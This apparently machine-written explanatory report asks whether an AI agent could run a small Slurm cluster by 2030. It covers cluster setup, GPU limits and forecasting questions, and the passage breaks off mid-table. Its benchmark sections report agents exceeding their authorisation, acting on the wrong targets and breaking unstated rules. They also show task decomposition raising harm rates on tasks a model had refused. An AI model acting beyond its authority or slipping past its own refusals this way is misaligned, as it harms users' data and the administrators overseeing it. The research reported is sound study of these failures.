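# Can an AI agent run a small compute cluster on its own by 2030?

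## The cluster, the administrator's job and what the question asks

A compute cluster is a group of networked computers that people share for work too large for one machine, such as simulating molecules or training neural networks. The biggest clusters fill buildings, but many occupy a few racks in a department's server room. A system administrator installs the software on these machines, opens accounts for users and repairs what breaks. The job comes with root access, which gives the administrator unrestricted rights on a machine, including the right to delete anything on it.

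An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, read the results and choose the next step. Agents already write and test software this way. The question is whether, by 2030, an agent with root access to a cluster of 10 to 100 machines could do the administrator's job from the kind of loosely worded instructions people give a human colleague. The answer depends on what the job includes and how much the agent must demonstrate to count as able to do it.

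### A cluster of forty machines

A small cluster might consist of forty machines, or nodes, in a university department. One is the head node, which runs the shared services, and another is a storage server. The other 38 are compute nodes, which run users' jobs. Six of those have GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training neural networks.

Real departments run clusters of about this size. Brown University lists 49 nodes in its computer science cluster, with 2,288 cores across several generations of processor. The University of Chicago's *AI Cluster* (2026) lists 158 GPUs of three models and 483 terabytes of storage. At the small end, *be0wulf cluster* is one person's notes on linking seven office computers. Their section on game servers consists of the line "try to remember how you did this lol", an example of the missing documentation that people who inherit a small cluster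 often face.

The forty-node layout follows OpenHPC's *Cluster Building Recipes* (2025), an installation guide from a project that packages common cluster software. The head node connects to the building's network, where the users are, and to a private network, on which it starts and manages the compute nodes. The guide's compute nodes are stateless, meaning they keep no operating system of their own and fetch a copy of a shared image from the head node each time they start. The administrator changes the software on all 38 compute nodes by editing the image and restarting them, so a mistake in the image can spread to all of them too. Some clusters add a second, faster network, such as InfiniBand, for jobs whose parts exchange data constantly.

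Users' files sit on shared storage, so a user sees the same home directory from every node, but shared storage is slower than a node's own drive. *Cluster Overview*, the documentation of a much smaller deep-learning cluster, lists about 1.2 gigabytes a second for shared storage and 3 to 5 for a node's local drive, and advises users to copy their training data to the local drive first.

TJHSST's *slurm administration*, from a high school in Virginia that runs its own cluster, explains that each user needs both a login in the central directory and a registration under the same name in the job scheduler. The scheduler is the software that queues users' jobs and assigns them to nodes, so a student with only the login can get onto the cluster but cannot run anything there.

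Small monitoring programs on every node report load, memory and GPU activity to a collector on the head node, which stores and graphs the figures.

Finally, each server contains a management controller, a small separate computer that can turn the server on and off remotely. DMTF, the industry body behind the Redfish standard for these controllers, describes the controller as typically an independent microprocessor with its own firmware. Because it is independent, it normally still responds when the server's operating system has crashed. OpenHPC assumes that the head node can reach every compute node's controller to manage power and view the console remotely. Without these controllers, an agent would have to ask a person to restart a frozen machine by hand.

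### One job from submission to result

Suppose a chemist wants to run a simulation on two nodes. She logs in and writes a short script. The first lines specify how many nodes the job needs and for how long, and the rest are the commands to run. She submits the script to the cluster's scheduler, the open-source program Slurm, and receives a job number.

Slurm handles the job with two kinds of program, according to the *Overview* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. A central controller on the head node keeps track of the nodes and the queue. A smaller program on every compute node waits for work, runs it, returns the status and waits again. The controller places the job in a partition, which is a named group of nodes with its own limits on running time, job size and permitted users, and ranks it there by priority.

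While the job waits, the queue listing shows it as pending and gives a reason. SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide* lists two typical reasons: the resources are not yet available, or a job with higher priority is ahead. Once two nodes are free, the controller allocates them for the requested time. The script starts on the first node and launches tasks on both. Slurm does not automatically copy programs or data to the nodes, so the chemist's files must already be somewhere that both nodes can read. A failure of the shared storage can therefore stop most of the cluster at once, even if every compute node is working. When the job finishes, its output is in a file in her home directory and the two nodes become available for other jobs.

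The same guide also shows a job that needs six nodes waiting in a partition of ten. Four of the nodes are idle, three are busy and three have stopped responding. The queue lists the reason for the wait as a lack of resources, so the cluster would look full to the job's owner. An administrator who checked the nodes would see that restoring the three unresponsive ones would leave seven free, enough for the job to start immediately.

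### The administrator's week

Boise State University's *Job Standard for Systems Engineer 1* describes a post for someone with about two years' experience of research clusters. The engineer spends 60% of the time managing user accounts, helping researchers run their applications, solving job submission problems, watching disk space, acting on monitoring results, handling backup needs, fixing faults, keeping the equipment inventory and writing documentation. The department decides how the engineer spends another 35%. The engineer also joins a round-the-clock on-call rota and occasionally lifts servers weighing up to 35 pounds.

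Other employers' lists overlap heavily with this one. Florida International University's *HPC Systems Administrator I* (2026), which advertises a post paying $65,000 to $75,000 a year, adds cabling, network switches, rack power, testing and installing patches, and being available for emergencies, including hurricanes. The University of Exeter's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Systems Administrator* (2025) adds reporting on usage, cost recovery and environmental impact, and helping researchers plan the computing side of grant proposals.

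None of these documents breaks the week down by the hour, and quiet weeks differ a great deal from bad ones. A plausible week on the forty-node cluster would involve the duties below. The right-hand column shows the division of labour assumed in the forecasting question.

| Duty | Examples from one week | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| User requests | Open two accounts; install a chemistry package; explain why a job will not start | Agent, once people have decided who may have an account |
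| Configuration | Change a partition's time limit; add a repaired node to the scheduler | Agent |
| Faults | Bring back three nodes that stopped responding | Agent |
| Patches | Test a security update and restart nodes between jobs | Agent |
| Backups | Check that last night's copy is complete; restore a deleted directory | Agent |
| Purchases | Read the usage figures; specify replacement disks or a new node | Agent specifies, people approve the spending |
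| Physical repair | Swap a disk; reseat a cable; mount a server in the rack | People, on the agent's instructions |

The work in the last row is a substantial part of the job. ICER's *A Day in the Life of a System Administrator* follows Kelly Climer of Michigan State University's supercomputing centre. Climer spent the morning in the data centre with two colleagues and a forklift, installing and wiring GPU nodes, and the afternoon at a desk making those nodes available to users. Software could have taken over only the afternoon's work. New nodes do not arrive every week, but an administrator must also always be ready to replace broken disks and memory, according to the course slides of ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste.

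A forty-node cluster rarely needs a full-time administrator. Red Hat Research (2026) reports that teams of two or three often manage university research clusters with thousands of machines, because such clusters run fairly few large, specialised workloads. ICER has a larger staff, with nine administrators. The owners of a small cluster may share an administrator with other groups or buy the service from a central office. Under the University of Illinois' *High Performance Computing (HPC)/Cluster Management* service, engineering staff advise on purchases, set up the scheduler, install software and patch the system for a base fee plus a yearly charge per node. They answer within one business day and require root access to everything they support. An agent would need no more access than these staff already require. It would also replace only part of a salary, which weakens the financial case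 for using one instead of a human on any single small cluster.

### How an agent works on a cluster

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, memory and command loop. On a cluster, the main tool is usually SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote machine and running commands there.

Suppose a researcher writes, "Some of the machines have been dead since the weekend, can you get them back?" The harness sends this message to the model together with standing instructions about the cluster. The model returns a command that lists the state of every node. The harness runs the command on the head node over SSH, adds the output to the record of the conversation and sends the record back to the model. The model can then identify the three nodes that do not respond. Its next command might check, through their management controllers,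 whether they have power. If two are on but frozen, the model can read their consoles for an error message and then restart them. If the third has no power and will not start, somebody has to go and look at it. The loop ends when the model gives a final reply without a command, or when the harness reaches a limit on time, steps or money.

The agent receives only what commands and sensors report, so it can detect a burning smell or a loose cable only if a person mentions it or its side effects show up in those reports. Between runs, the agent does nothing until a timer, an alert or a user's message starts the loop again, and the model has no record of last month's repair unless the harness saved a note of it. The harness also needs to run on a machine separate from those the agent repairs. If it runs on the head node, a careless restart of that node cuts the agent off mid-task.

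*Beyond DevOps* is a personal account of handing over databases, servers and a cluster to Claude, Anthropic's model. At first the agent failed to connect over SSH, misread error messages and tried the same broken command three times in a row. Results improved sharply after the author wrote short instructions for the things that kept going wrong. One enthusiast's account is weak evidence of how often agents succeed, but it does suggest that performance depends on the harness and the written guidance as well as on the model. A fair test therefore has to fix in advance how much of that guidance people may supply.

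### How forecasters have posed the question

The closest existing questions come from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money. One of them, *AI "devops" #1*, asks whether an AI will be able to join an organisation as a software developer by 2028. The AI gets root permissions on a workstation and access to the team's chat, where it can ask questions and request further permissions. Within five business days it must set up a machine that can download, build and edit one of the organisation's main codebases, and it must get one change accepted, however trivial. It must do this in at least three different environments, which rules out a system built for a single company's setup.

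The same author's second market, Manifold's *AI "devops" #2*, is nearer to cluster administration. It is about whether an AI will by 2030 handle the technical tasks of an entry-level devops engineer, someone who looks after the systems that run an organisation's software. The AI works on a commercial cloud through the same web pages and command-line tools that people use, with no special access. In response to requests from users and managers, it must create and remove computing and storage resources, build a machine image to a given specification and start machines from it, run basic data queries, set up a new service, and assign access rights sensibly (making everyone an administrator fails). The author excludes "soft tasks" such as helping to plan the organisation's cloud policy. Traders put the chance of a yes above 50% in both markets.

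Running a cluster of physical machines involves more than the cloud market requires. In a commercial cloud, the provider owns the hardware, and the customer can simply replace a malfunctioning machine with a new one. The market's example tasks don't include diagnosing faults, restoring backups or keeping systems working over a period of time. An agent could therefore meet every listed criterion in an afternoon and still be a poor choice to run forty ageing servers unsupervised.

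The developer market also resolves to no if nobody attempts the test, which its author considers reasonably likely. A commenter asks whether ability alone is enough or a company must make the attempt. A third market from the same author, Manifold's *AI for AI 2*, is about AI's ability to do senior machine-learning engineering. It covers the technical part of the job as people did it in 2024, and the final judgement will admittedly be somewhat subjective. AI may be able to do a job years before anyone uses it for that job, so a forecast that mixes ability and adoption will be hard to interpret whatever the outcome.

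### Three versions of the question

"By 2030" most naturally means before 1 January 2030, and all three versions below use that deadline. Some people use the phrase to mean by the end of 2030, which adds twelve months, and Manifold displays only the year for its cloud market.

Throughout, people may say what they want, answer the agent's questions about their preferences, decide who gets an account and approve spending. They may also do physical work and describe what they see while doing it. They may not type commands on the cluster, diagnose faults, supply fixes or approve the agent's commands one by one. Like a human administrator, the agent may use written guidance that exists before the period begins and contact a vendor's support desk. If someone rewrites the harness during the period to get past a particular fault, that counts as human help. The job covers the technical duties in the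 table, including replies to users, but not training courses, committee work or advice on grant proposals.

In the **demonstration version**, the question is whether an agent can do the job on a test cluster for some weeks. Four weeks is a sensible minimum because it allows time for a round of patches and for faults that appear only some time after a change. The machines may be virtual, and the testers may play the users and plant the faults. A yes requires a published trial on 10 to 100 machines in which the agent handles a realistic mixture of requests, faults, patches and restores about as well as a competent human administrator, without permanently losing users' data or needing a person to rescue the cluster. If nobody runs such a trial, the answer is no, though that is unlikely to be the reason for a no because virtual machines are cheap.

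**The unattended-year version** requires an agent to run a real cluster with real users for twelve consecutive months, while people do only physical work and state what they want. The cluster must stay about as available and as secure as users could expect under a human administrator, again with no permanent loss of data and no rescue. One well-documented case is enough. A full year that ends before 2030 has to begin by 1 January 2029, so the agent and an owner willing to trust it must both exist by then, only about two years after the end of 2026. The looser deadline would move the latest start to 1 January 2030.

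**The common-practice version** asks whether many organisations run small clusters this way. A reasonable threshold for "many" is one in ten of the organisations with clusters of 10 to 100 machines. Surveys of cluster owners would be the best evidence. Sales figures for AI administration tools would be weaker evidence, because an organisation can buy such a tool and still have a person check every command. The answer is yes only if that share of owners have handed over the routine work and root access, and no longer assign a human administrator to do that work.

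## Turning a vague instruction into a definite plan

People may tell the agent what they want and leave it to work out the rest. Suppose the professor in charge of the forty-node cluster writes, "Stop the students hogging the GPUs before the paper deadline." An administrator who had worked in the department for years would know roughly what she meant. A newcomer, human or AI, could take her literally and destroy days of somebody's work.

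### What the GPU request leaves out

"Students" might mean undergraduates, or might include the doctoral students writing the paper. Somebody could be hogging GPUs by using a dozen at once, by using two for a fortnight, or by reserving some and leaving them idle. Several groups may have deadlines that month. The professor hasn't said whether to cancel jobs already running or only to hold back new ones.

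The agent can look up a lot before it asks her anything. Slurm's accounting records list how many GPUs each user has held and for how long, and the monitoring data show whether those GPUs were busy. The central directory lists which accounts belong to students. Past tickets (saved requests and replies) may include the same complaint from last year and what the administrator did about it.

Suppose the six GPU nodes have four GPUs each, for a total of 24. The records show that three master's students are using 16 of them for their own projects and a fourth is using four for the paper. Cancelling every student's jobs would therefore hurt the team the professor wants to help.

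| Gap | What the agent can look up | What only the professor can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a student | Directory groups; members of the paper's project | Whether doctoral students count |
| What hogging is | GPUs held, for how long, and how busy | How many GPUs are a fair share |
| Which deadline | Shared calendar; the conference's website | Which paper comes first |
| Running jobs | Hours run so far; whether the program saves its progress | Whether the paper is worth losing that work |

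The agent can now send one short message with a proposal in it, so that the professor only has to correct what is wrong. Once she has replied, the agent writes the policy down:

- Each student may use at most four GPUs at a time. "Student" means any account in the directory's undergraduate or master's group.
- Waiting jobs from the deadline team start before everyone else's.
- Jobs that are already running continue to the end.
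- The policy expires at noon on 16 March, the day after the deadline.

The professor and the students can read this plan and object to it, and the agent can check the queue against it. A few Slurm settings are enough to enforce it. The expiry date prevents a forgotten temporary limit from keeping students waiting in May while GPUs sit idle. If running jobs are left alone, the deadline team gets the 16 GPUs only as those jobs finish, so the professor should make that choice.

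### When to ask and when to act

Every question delays the work and takes somebody's time, so an agent that asked about everything would be of little use. Asking is worthwhile when the probability of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm from the delay.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general rule from decision theory for when an agent should ask the user a question. The agent lists what the user might mean and gives each meaning a probability. For each possible action, it averages the value of the outcome over those meanings, weighted by probability, and the highest average is the value of acting now. To find the value of asking first, it works out the best action after each possible answer and averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. The agent asks only if the gain over acting now exceeds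 the burden of asking. If the answer would remove all doubt and only a wrong guess does harm, the gain is the probability of a wrong guess times that harm.

Suppose the agent is inclined to cancel the three students' jobs but estimates a 30% chance that the professor would object. The jobs have run on 16 GPUs for 50 hours without saving their progress, so cancelling them would waste 800 GPU-hours. The expected loss is 30% of that, or 240 GPU-hours. If the agent asks first and the professor takes three hours to answer, the deadline team loses the use of 16 GPUs for that time, or 48 GPU-hours. The agent should therefore ask. Cancelling at once would make sense only if the chance of an objection were below 6%.

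Reading the students' scripts could reverse this answer. If their programs save progress every hour, cancelling wastes at most 16 GPU-hours, and the expected loss drops to about 5 GPU-hours, well below the loss from waiting.

The agent can also start with a step it can undo. Suppose eight of the 16 GPUs are about to come free and the three students have more jobs waiting. The agent could put the waiting jobs on hold and tell the professor in a message that also asks about the running ones. If she objects three hours later, the agent releases the jobs, and the students have lost 24 GPU-hours. With a 30% chance of an objection, the expected loss is about 7 GPU-hours. If the agent instead did nothing until she answered, the deadline team would lose the same 24 GPU-hours, and more if the students' new jobs then ran for days. So the agent should place the hold without waiting for her answer. The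 calculation changes if the hold would make a student miss a thesis deadline, because releasing the job afterwards would not undo that.

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the probabilities it used came from the models themselves, so an agent that is wrongly certain of what the professor means will calculate that it doesn't need to ask.

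Models give some weight to whether an action can be undone. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models pairs of scenarios that differed in a single feature. In one pair, the user asks for a tidier downloads folder, and the proposed action either moves a file to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. Models chose to go ahead less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. But every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out the task itself than when it judged a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A test that only has an agent judge proposed actions would therefore overestimate how often it stops to ask when doing the work. All three human annotators agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, so there is often no single right answer about when to ask.

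### Experiments that withhold requirements

Since 2025, several groups have deliberately removed information from tasks and measured how agents respond. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 software issues from GitHub and had a model rewrite each one with less detail. Six models worked from the full issue, the shortened issue, or the shortened issue with a simulated user who knew the missing details. The models rarely asked questions unless explicitly prompted to interact. When the prompt required them to ask, results improved by up to 74% over the shortened issue alone. The stronger models used the answers well, with Claude Sonnet 4 recovering 89% of its full-information performance, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

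Some gaps in an instruction also become apparent only after work has begun, as when the agent finds that one of the students is on the deadline team. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 database and programming tasks with three to five such gaps in each, and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated person. With all the information supplied, four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three tries. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 5–39%. The best of them on these tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, resolved 61% of the gaps, and slightly over half of its questions were relevant. No model solved even 10% of the programming tasks. The scoring is harsh, because a single unresolved gap can fail a task. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, and it then completed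 more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. Developers can therefore work directly on agents' poor judgement about asking.

Newer models still have the problem. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 43 planning tasks that resemble allocating GPUs, such as scheduling drivers and nurses. It scored each plan from 0 for the best possible to 1 for one nobody could carry out. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans averaged 0.03 when it had all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for some of them. When it had to ask, 58% of its first plans were unworkable.

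Tang and colleagues also planted decoys, facts that sounded just as important but did not change the best plan. For example, an early return time might matter for one van but not for another. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the decoys, so their questions only weakly favored the facts that mattered. Telling the models that a plan was wrong helped a great deal. After up to two revisions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.14 or better on the smaller tasks but still 0.82 on most of the large ones.

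The simulated user in this test answered only questions about specific items, so the agent learned nothing by asking "any other constraints?" The professor would probably answer that question, which makes her easier to work with. But real people were harder to work with in another respect. When 19 volunteers played the user, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

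How people phrase requests also affects how well agents do the task. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users of different ages and backgrounds put 74 web tasks in their own words. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, average task completion fell from 69% to 44%. The agents asked 609 questions, but only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the loss. In most cases where an agent lost points, it had tried to do what the user asked but got it wrong, so better questions would fix only part of the problem.

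A missing prohibition is especially dangerous for an administrator, because the agent can break the rule while the task appears to go perfectly. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 practical computer tasks, with either full instructions or instructions missing the goal, the context or the constraints. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, 19.4% with the context missing and 12.5% with the goal missing. With the constraints missing, they finished the work in 77.5% of runs but never succeeded, because every finished run broke a rule that nobody had mentioned. The zero is partly a result of the design, since the testers did not answer questions, but agents rarely asked about constraints anyway. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in one harness and about 10% in the other three, so the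 program around the model strongly affects whether it asks.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match to the GPU request. It uses 2,208 versions of 69 operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch or raising a temporary processor quota, and varies how clearly the instruction identifies the action and its target. In runs where agents acted, they touched the wrong thing or went too far 56–68% of the time, depending on the model and harness. The share of those runs that succeeded safely fell from 67.9% with a precisely named target to 8.6% with the vaguest. Agents did worst on infrastructure and capacity tasks, exceeding the intended scope in 77.2% of runs. Changing a GPU limit is this type of task, because one setting affects every user.

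Agents in that study asked more often when the target was unclear. But they acted almost as often in high-impact cases (64.0%) as in low-impact ones (65.5%). Under the ask-or-act rule, they should have been more cautious when a mistake could do more damage. The models were small or old by late 2026 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4), so the exact rates probably overstate the risk from a current leading model.

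Stronger models overstep less often, though still too often for unsupervised root access. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents did something the user had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The best setup, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 10.5%. The rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% where it did not. This is a correlation, and agents may ask more questions in runs where they are already being more careful. Giving the models more time to reason made no overall difference.

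The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), then interrupted them with the missing information at set points in the task. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned the true goal had a success score of 0.40. Learning it after 10% of the work raised the score to 0.78, but learning it after 30% raised it only to 0.50. Missing input data did less harm, and supplying it still helped until about halfway through. When the agents chose for themselves whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. For the GPU request, the agent should find out which paper the professor means before it designs any limits, but it can get the list of student accounts later.

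These experiments compare how agents perform on incomplete and complete instructions, but they don't test how a human administrator new to the department would perform. They do show that an agent's ability to carry out a precise order is a poor predictor of how it will handle the professor's message.

### Clear instructions that lead to harm

Some requests need no clarification but are still dangerous. Suppose a professor asks the agent to email the setup notes to a new student, and the notes contain the root password. The agent would discover the problem only by reading the file.

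*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, April 2026) tested agents on 300 desktop tasks of this type. Every instruction was harmless in itself, but the danger came from the surroundings, such as a fake login page, or from the result, such as sending out a document with credentials in it. Most of the agents caused harm on more than 90% of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so on 73.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus on 48.0%. A task counted as harmful if any of three attempts caused harm, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. The agents also worked from screenshots, and some task categories, such as gambling sites, have little to do with running a cluster.

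How the agents failed is more relevant. When the Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step. Once they had started, they rarely stopped when evidence of danger appeared. In tasks with malicious code, both models read a project's instructions and ran its setup script without reading the script first. An administrator's agent would face the same situation whenever a researcher asked it to install a package.

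Dividing the work among several agents increased the rate of harm. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose to 92.7% when another model split up the task and passed it the pieces. On 43 tasks that Sonnet had earlier refused, replacing the original request with the list of pieces raised the rate from 27.9% to 79.1%. On a cluster, an agent that hands parts of a job to helpers should therefore pass on the purpose as well as the steps. A standing instruction to check for harm halved Claude 4.5 Opus's rate on a set of its most consistent failures, but the model still did damage on half of them.

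### Local knowledge in writing

Much of the information a newcomer lacks is the same for every request, so somebody can write it down once. Purdue University's research computing centre, RCAC, does this for the AI agents that researchers run on its clusters. RCAC's *Context Files (/etc/agents.d)* reproduces the five short documents for one cluster, Gautschi, which cover the operating system, storage, software, Slurm and policy. The centre joins them into one file and links it to the filename that each agent harness looks for, so the agent has the text before it runs its first command. In *Hello Computer*, Lentner (2026) argues that the cluster's operator should write this material, because the operator knows what a partition or a quota means locally and can supply the same text to every agent.

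Most entries state a fact, give the correct command, prohibit a likely mistake and explain why. Many are aimed at errors that an agent makes when it fills gaps with what is usual elsewhere:

| Likely error | Guidance in the files |
|---|---|
| Inventing a partition or software module | A list of valid partitions; a command that searches for modules |
| Charging a job to "standby" as if it were an account | "Standby" is a class of service, with its own option |
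| Writing a job script for a different scheduler | Use Slurm options only |
| Assuming a storage quota | Run the command that reports the current figure |
| Keeping important data in temporary storage | The system deletes files there after 60 days without use |
| Deleting many files or cancelling many jobs | Confirm with the user first |
| Treating a container as a safe place to experiment | Users' real files are writable from inside it |

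The files leave out quotas and account balances because these change, and a stale number would mislead the agent. RCAC describes the scheme as a prototype and has not published any measurement of how many errors it prevents.

Other experiments suggest that agents usually follow rules that are written down. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents kept to the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the instructions included them and in 4.7% when the instructions left them out. Pochampally found that three models scored between 97.3% and 100% at following explicit written rules. Those tests used short tasks with few rules, so compliance may be lower when an agent has read pages of guidance and worked for hours.

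Purdue's agents are also safer than the one in the forecast. They have an ordinary user's permissions and are instructed in the files not to seek root access. An agent that ran the whole cluster would need a longer document, covering who may approve what, which machines are fragile and what counts as an emergency. No such document could have specified in advance which paper mattered to the professor this March. But the agent can add her answers to the file, such as that she counts master's students as students and prefers to let running jobs finish, so that it has fewer questions for her before the next deadline.

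## Configuring the scheduler and the software around it

The professor has agreed to a limit of four GPUs per student, and the agent now has to make Slurm enforce it. Storing the limit takes three short commands, but Slurm will enforce it only if several earlier parts of the installation are set up correctly. The students must be in the accounting database, the nodes must declare their GPUs, and the operating system must restrict each job to the GPUs that Slurm gave it.

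### Installing Slurm in order

SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* begins with user IDs and clocks, which must be right before Slurm starts. Linux records a file's owner as a number, so each user needs the same number on every node. If the chemist is user 1041 on the head node and 1052 on one compute node, her job gets a "permission denied" error when it tries to open her files on that node. The error occurs only there, so it looks to her like a random fault. Clocks matter because Slurm's programs normally authenticate their messages with MUNGE, a service that stamps each message with the time. When a node's clock is several minutes off, the other programs reject its messages and the queue lists the node as not responding.

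MUNGE also needs an identical secret key on every node. A node with an old copy of the key looks dead to users too, even though its hardware and network work. If too many people can read the key, there is no symptom, but SchedMD warns that users with root access on a workstation that submits jobs could read it and run jobs as root on the cluster.

The next component is the controller, which saves its list of running and waiting jobs to disk every few seconds. If it starts without access to that list, it cancels all of those jobs. An agent could restart the controller dozens of times without trouble and then lose everyone's work by mistyping the path to that list.

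The accounting database stores the list of users, their past usage and their limits. SchedMD recommends adding it only after the basic system works. Until an administrator switches on enforcement, Slurm ignores the limits and runs jobs from people who are not in the database. Switching enforcement on too early locks users out. In the SchedMD support ticket *Experiencing issue when have "AccountingStorageEnforce" in slurm.conf*, no user had access to the default quality of service, a named set of limits and priorities for a job. Users had to name another one with every job they submitted, unless the administrator gave them access to the default.

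The main configuration file then lists each node's processors and memory and groups the nodes into partitions. Slurm treats these figures as minimums. If the file gives the 192 gigabytes on the invoice and the operating system reports slightly less, Slurm marks the node as down and sends it no jobs. If the file overstated the memory of all 38 compute nodes this way, every job would wait while the cluster sat idle. Running `slurmd -C` on a node prints the figures that node reports.

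Slurm does not manage GPUs until the configuration declares them, as SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling* explains. If a node declares four GPUs and one fails, Slurm drains the node. Running jobs continue, but no new ones can start, even on the three healthy GPUs. An agent might try to make those GPUs available again by changing the declared count from four to three. Debian's copy of the Slurm manual warns that removing a GPU from a node's configuration without first draining the node aborts the jobs using that node's GPUs.

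The last step confines each job to the processors, memory and devices it was allocated. Slurm does this through cgroups, a Linux feature that limits what a group of processes can use. SchedMD's *Control Group in Slurm* describes the cgroup plugin as the only one that can guarantee those boundaries, but SchedMD's *cgroup.conf* manual page lists confinement of cores, memory and devices as off by default. Leaving it off can make other people's jobs slow down or run out of memory for no reason their owners can find. In *Issue with Enforcing GPU Usage Limits in Slurm*, lyz (2025) described a user with a limit of two GPUs whose program named all four on the node and used them. Sean (2025) replied with a recommendation to add `ConstrainDevices=yes` and restart Slurm's program on the nodes.

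Confinement also changes how jobs fail. When a job exceeds its memory limit, Linux kills one or more of its processes but may leave others running, so the job may still be listed as running after it has stopped making progress.

### How Slurm orders the queue

Once jobs run, Slurm has to decide which of the waiting ones to consider first. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* defines a job's priority as a weighted sum. With *w* for a weight that the administrator sets, it is:

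priority = site adjustment + *w*₁ × age + *w*₂ × association + *w*₃ × fair share + *w*₄ × job size + *w*₅ × partition + *w*₆ × quality of service + weighted sum of requested resources − nice value

Each weighted factor ranges from 0 to 1. Age grows with waiting time up to a set maximum. Fair share is high for users who have used less than their promised portion of the cluster, and recent use counts more than old use. The association is the user's record in the accounting database. The site adjustment lets an administrator raise or lower a job's priority, and the nice value lets users lower the priority of their own jobs.

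Suppose the cluster uses SchedMD's sample weights, and the age term reaches its maximum after 14 days. A student who has used the GPUs heavily has a one-node job that has been waiting for a week. A member of the deadline team, who has used the GPUs little, submits a two-node job to the same partition. The association and requested-resource terms are zero for both jobs.

| Factor | Weight | Student's job | Team's job |
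|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1,000 | 0.50 → 500 | 0 → 0 |
| Fair share | 10,000 | 0.20 → 2,000 | 0.60 → 6,000 |
| Job size | 1,000 | 0.03 → 30 | 0.05 → 50 |
| Partition | 1,000 | 1.00 → 1,000 | 1.00 → 1,000 |
| Quality of service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Priority** | | **3,530** | **7,050** |

The team's new job goes ahead of the student's job, which has waited a week. Another week of waiting would raise the student's job only to a priority of 4,030, so it would overtake the team's job only if the two users' fair-share factors changed.

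These weights would not always start the deadline team's waiting jobs first, as the professor asked. If the team had been computing heavily all winter, its fair-share factor would be low just when she wanted its jobs at the front. The agent could give the team a quality of service with a high priority, but it would also have to raise the weight on quality of service, which is zero. The other factors in the table can contribute at most 13,000 points, so a weight of 14,000 would put the team's jobs first, as long as every other quality of service has a priority of zero and nobody has adjusted the priority of individual jobs.

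Jobs also don't always start in priority order. Under backfill scheduling, Slurm lets a small job start ahead of higher-priority jobs if it won't delay any of their expected start times. If a student complains that someone jumped the queue, the scheduler may be working correctly, and an agent that prevented this would leave nodes idle.

### Enforcing four GPUs per student

The agent can now create a quality of service for students. The first two commands below follow the pattern for a one-GPU limit in SchedMD's *Limit TRES per user across the cluster*. The third assigns the new limit to one student, and the agent repeats that command for every account in the undergraduate and master's groups.

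```
sacctmgr add qos student
sacctmgr modify qos student set MaxTRESPerUser=gres/gpu=4 Flags=DenyOnLimit
sacctmgr modify user anna set qos=student defaultqos=student
```

The master's student on the deadline team needs a separate quality of service that combines the four-GPU limit with the team's higher priority. Giving the student one quality of service for the limit and another for the priority would allow four GPUs under each, or eight in total.

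According to SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)*, Slurm refuses a job at submission if the `DenyOnLimit` flag is set and the job could never fit within the limits. Without the flag, Slurm leaves the job waiting. Refusing it is kinder, because a student who asks for five GPUs learns at once that the job will not run.

The students must also have records in the accounting database, the enforcement setting must include limits and quality of service, and Slurm must track GPUs in its accounts. SchedMD's *Set QOS for GRES:GPU=6* explains that without tracking, Slurm cannot count the GPUs and so does not apply the limit. Limits on a particular model of GPU also have a loophole. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* points out that a limit of one Tesla doesn't stop a user who asks for two GPUs of any kind from getting two Teslas.

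Experienced people miss these dependencies. Pappas (2021), in *What are the QOS sacctmgr commands to set the below for all*, asked SchedMD's support desk how to limit each user to 24 GPUs. The engineer sent instructions after a limit of four worked on a test system. On the customer's cluster, a user could still run 50 one-GPU jobs at once because enforcement was switched off, which the engineer apologised for not checking. After 40 days, the customer found that the limit worked only for root on another system, because root was the only user in the database, so an agent that tested its work as root would have reported success.

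A proper test therefore uses a student's account and includes jobs that should succeed as well as ones that should fail:

| Test | Correct result | What another result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A student requests five GPUs | Slurm refuses the job | The limit is not in force |
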